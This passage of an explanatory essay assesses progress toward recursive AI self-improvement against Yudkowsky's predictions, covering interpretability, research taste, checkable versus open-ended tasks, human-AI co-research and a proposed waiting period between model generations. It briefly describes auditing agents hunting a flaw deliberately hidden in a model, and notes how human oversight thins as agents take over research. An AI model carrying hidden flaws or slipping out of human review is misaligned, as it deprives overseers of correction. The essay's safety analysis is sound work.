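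The researchers needed special tools to see this, and with those tools they could satisfactorily explain the model's behaviour for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Adding two numbers is also a very small part of what a model does. To redesign itself, an AI would need the same kind of explanation for abilities such as planning a proof.

AI can do some of this investigation itself. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave an agent a model trained to have a hidden flaw, along with tools for examining the model's internal features. The agent identified the flaw in 13 per cent of its investigations. When a second program pooled the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. This is useful progress for safety, but finding one planted flaw requires much less than a general understanding of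 the model's design.

Researchers disagree about whether weights are as tangled as they look. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports on an essay in which Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, re-examines an early image-recognition network. He argues that a neuron that responds to both cars and cats, which had seemed a sign of hopeless complexity, is responding to a V shape they share. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, thinks the wider argument is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, is more pessimistic and estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model.

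The exact percentage depends on how one measures understanding, but even a hundredfold improvement on Hilton's figure would leave 99 per cent unexplained. The highest level in Yudkowsky's table requires an AI to use knowledge of its own thinking to connect an idea of intelligence to its code and stored data. Language models can discuss theories of intelligence and read the code that runs them. But they have very little of the knowledge of their own thinking needed to connect the two, and they cannot interpret the stored data, which now contain most of the design.

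Developers and the AIs that help them work around this by trial and error, but each serious test may take weeks and use a large share of the company's computers.

### Knowing what is worth trying

When experiments use so much computing, choosing the right ones matters a great deal. AI researchers call judgement about which experiments to run *research taste*. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten needs 100 experiments to get ten successes, while one whose ideas work one time in fifty needs 500.

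Some of METR's latest tests depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models tried to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The failure to design evaluations matters especially for a seed AI, because it has to judge its own changes. People supplied the evaluator for EURISKO, AlphaEvolve and the agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. A program that cannot devise a good test can still improve quickly, but only at what people already know how to measure.

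In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The usual explanation is that companies train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer. A computer can run a program or verify a proof in minutes, but a new research direction may take years to show its value, and by then many other things will have influenced the result.

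Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some support. It found faster progress on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to verify. It found no speedup on another test, in which models write machine-learning code without outside tools, but there was too little early data to rule one out. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

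Kinniment and colleagues, however, found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Both findings can be right. Suppose that performance doubles every 3.6 months on checkable tasks and once a year on the rest. After a year, it is ten times as high on checkable tasks and twice as high on the others, so judgement has improved a great deal even though the ratio between the two has grown fivefold. Automated research depends on whether judgement becomes good enough, which could happen even as the gap widens.

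Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, and a major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

An AI that solves famous mathematical problems must be choosing well among possible approaches, which requires taste. But people had already identified those problems as important, and a proof checker can confirm each solution. In AI research, an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and nobody can predict this by checking the reasoning. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI can choose good methods, but weaker evidence that it can choose good questions or make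 progress with few experiments.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the prospect of automated AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They expect the effects of AI on the world to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Patel forecasts what AI will be able to do, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Patel and the three authors disagree mainly over whether skills that AI learns on problems with checkable answers will carry over to research whose results are slow and ambiguous.

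The same uncertainty affects where AI belongs in the table's middle column, on kinds of self-improvement. Agents usually have plenty of possible changes to try, and developers tend to replace the base model before the agents run out, which fits the third stage. At the fourth stage, AI would sometimes improve itself enough to find kinds of improvement it could not find before. The faster progress at Anthropic might include a few changes like that, but it could also come from making many routine improvements sooner.

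### Which predictions about order came true

Yudkowsky's best prediction was that an AI would first improve small parts with clear measures of performance. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent improvement to a single routine is almost exactly what he described. The parts have since become much larger, as with Bun's half a million lines. But clear measures still matter, as shown by the difference between the proof checkers' results and METR's unused evaluations.

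He was also right that general ability would have to come before useful self-improvement. Nobody built today's systems by leaving a small, unintelligent program to rewrite itself. His informal test for AI of broadly human character was whether people talking to it recognise a mind at the other end. Chatbots could hold convincing conversations by 2023, when even the best could do little to improve AI. Self-rewriting scaffolds then began to work with stronger models but failed with weaker ones.

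Yudkowsky also correctly predicted that an AI could outdo people at programming before it equalled them overall. He saw no reason to expect an AI to have a humanlike balance of abilities, and thought it would probably pass quickly through any period of roughly human intelligence. The unevenness is now obvious, since the same agents can check training runs well but fail at most of the complex coding for inference. But he was partly wrong about the reason, because companies got good AI programmers by training general models on text and rewarding working programs, without designing a codic modality.

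The work has shifted from people to AI in roughly the order he gave. Early code-completion tools did little to speed up AI research. Agents later took over much of the routine work, while people supplied the ideas. This sequence was perhaps the easiest to predict, because almost all automation begins with people doing most of the work.

His expectations about self-understanding were the least accurate. He wrote that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after an AI had general intelligence and a good understanding of how the parts of its design produce the whole. AI now contributes substantially to making AI more intelligent, but no person or AI understands its weights in that way. In the terms of his older theory, models can invent better training methods but can barely notice what happens inside themselves.

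A defender of the prediction could reply that "true" recursive self-improvement means progress that continues without programmers, which no AI has achieved, so the prediction is still open. Perhaps today's trial and error will stall, and only an AI that understands its own weights will get further. METR found no sign of stalling at Anthropic, but people were still involved in the research. If AI takes over the research completely and progress continues without better interpretability, the prediction will have failed in this stronger form as well.

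### Keeping people involved

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that companies should build AI to do research with people rather than to take over completely. They list five things a system might learn to change about itself: its weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Existing methods change some of these. Full recursive self-improvement would change all five, and they still classed it as theoretical in December 2025.

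Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI should do research together for speed as well as safety. Many of the largest advances in AI combined new data with a new method, after people had explored many dead ends. In 2012, for example, researchers achieved a breakthrough in image recognition by training a network called AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Weston and Foerster expect people and AI to find the next such combination sooner if they work together, because people and AI are good at different things. People who take part at every step can also redirect the research if the AI is pursuing a badly stated goal.

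In their view, companies should train and test AI for this kind of collaboration, as they already do for coding. An AI would learn to help people identify problems, create benchmarks, design experiments and work out why something failed. METR's results suggest that benchmarks would be a good place to start, since models cannot yet design useful ones on their own.

The argument from speed will weaken if AI keeps improving, as Weston and Foerster expect. When people no longer add much, a company that leaves them out may move faster, and the case for keeping them will depend on safety alone. People also have limited attention. At OpenAI's August ratio, a researcher who spent all day reviewing agents' work would have less than 20 minutes for each hour of it. A person can be formally in charge of a project and still understand very little of what happens in it.

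In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed giving people more time by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The plan would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape the rules in their own favour.

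The wait would have the largest effect if AI research became very fast. If a company needs six months to develop each much stronger model, an additional 75 days would lengthen the cycle to about eight and a half months and slow progress by less than a third. If AI had shortened development to one month, the same 75 days would make each cycle about three and a half times as long. A 90-day wait would allow only about four such models a year, however fast the research became. The slowdown would be smaller if older models could keep helping with research during the wait.

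A company could try to avoid the rule by taking smaller steps. Ten improvements of 10 per cent would multiply a model's ability by about 2.6, yet none alone might count as "much stronger". Regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that went through the wait, and they would need tests that still worked on models more capable than any before.
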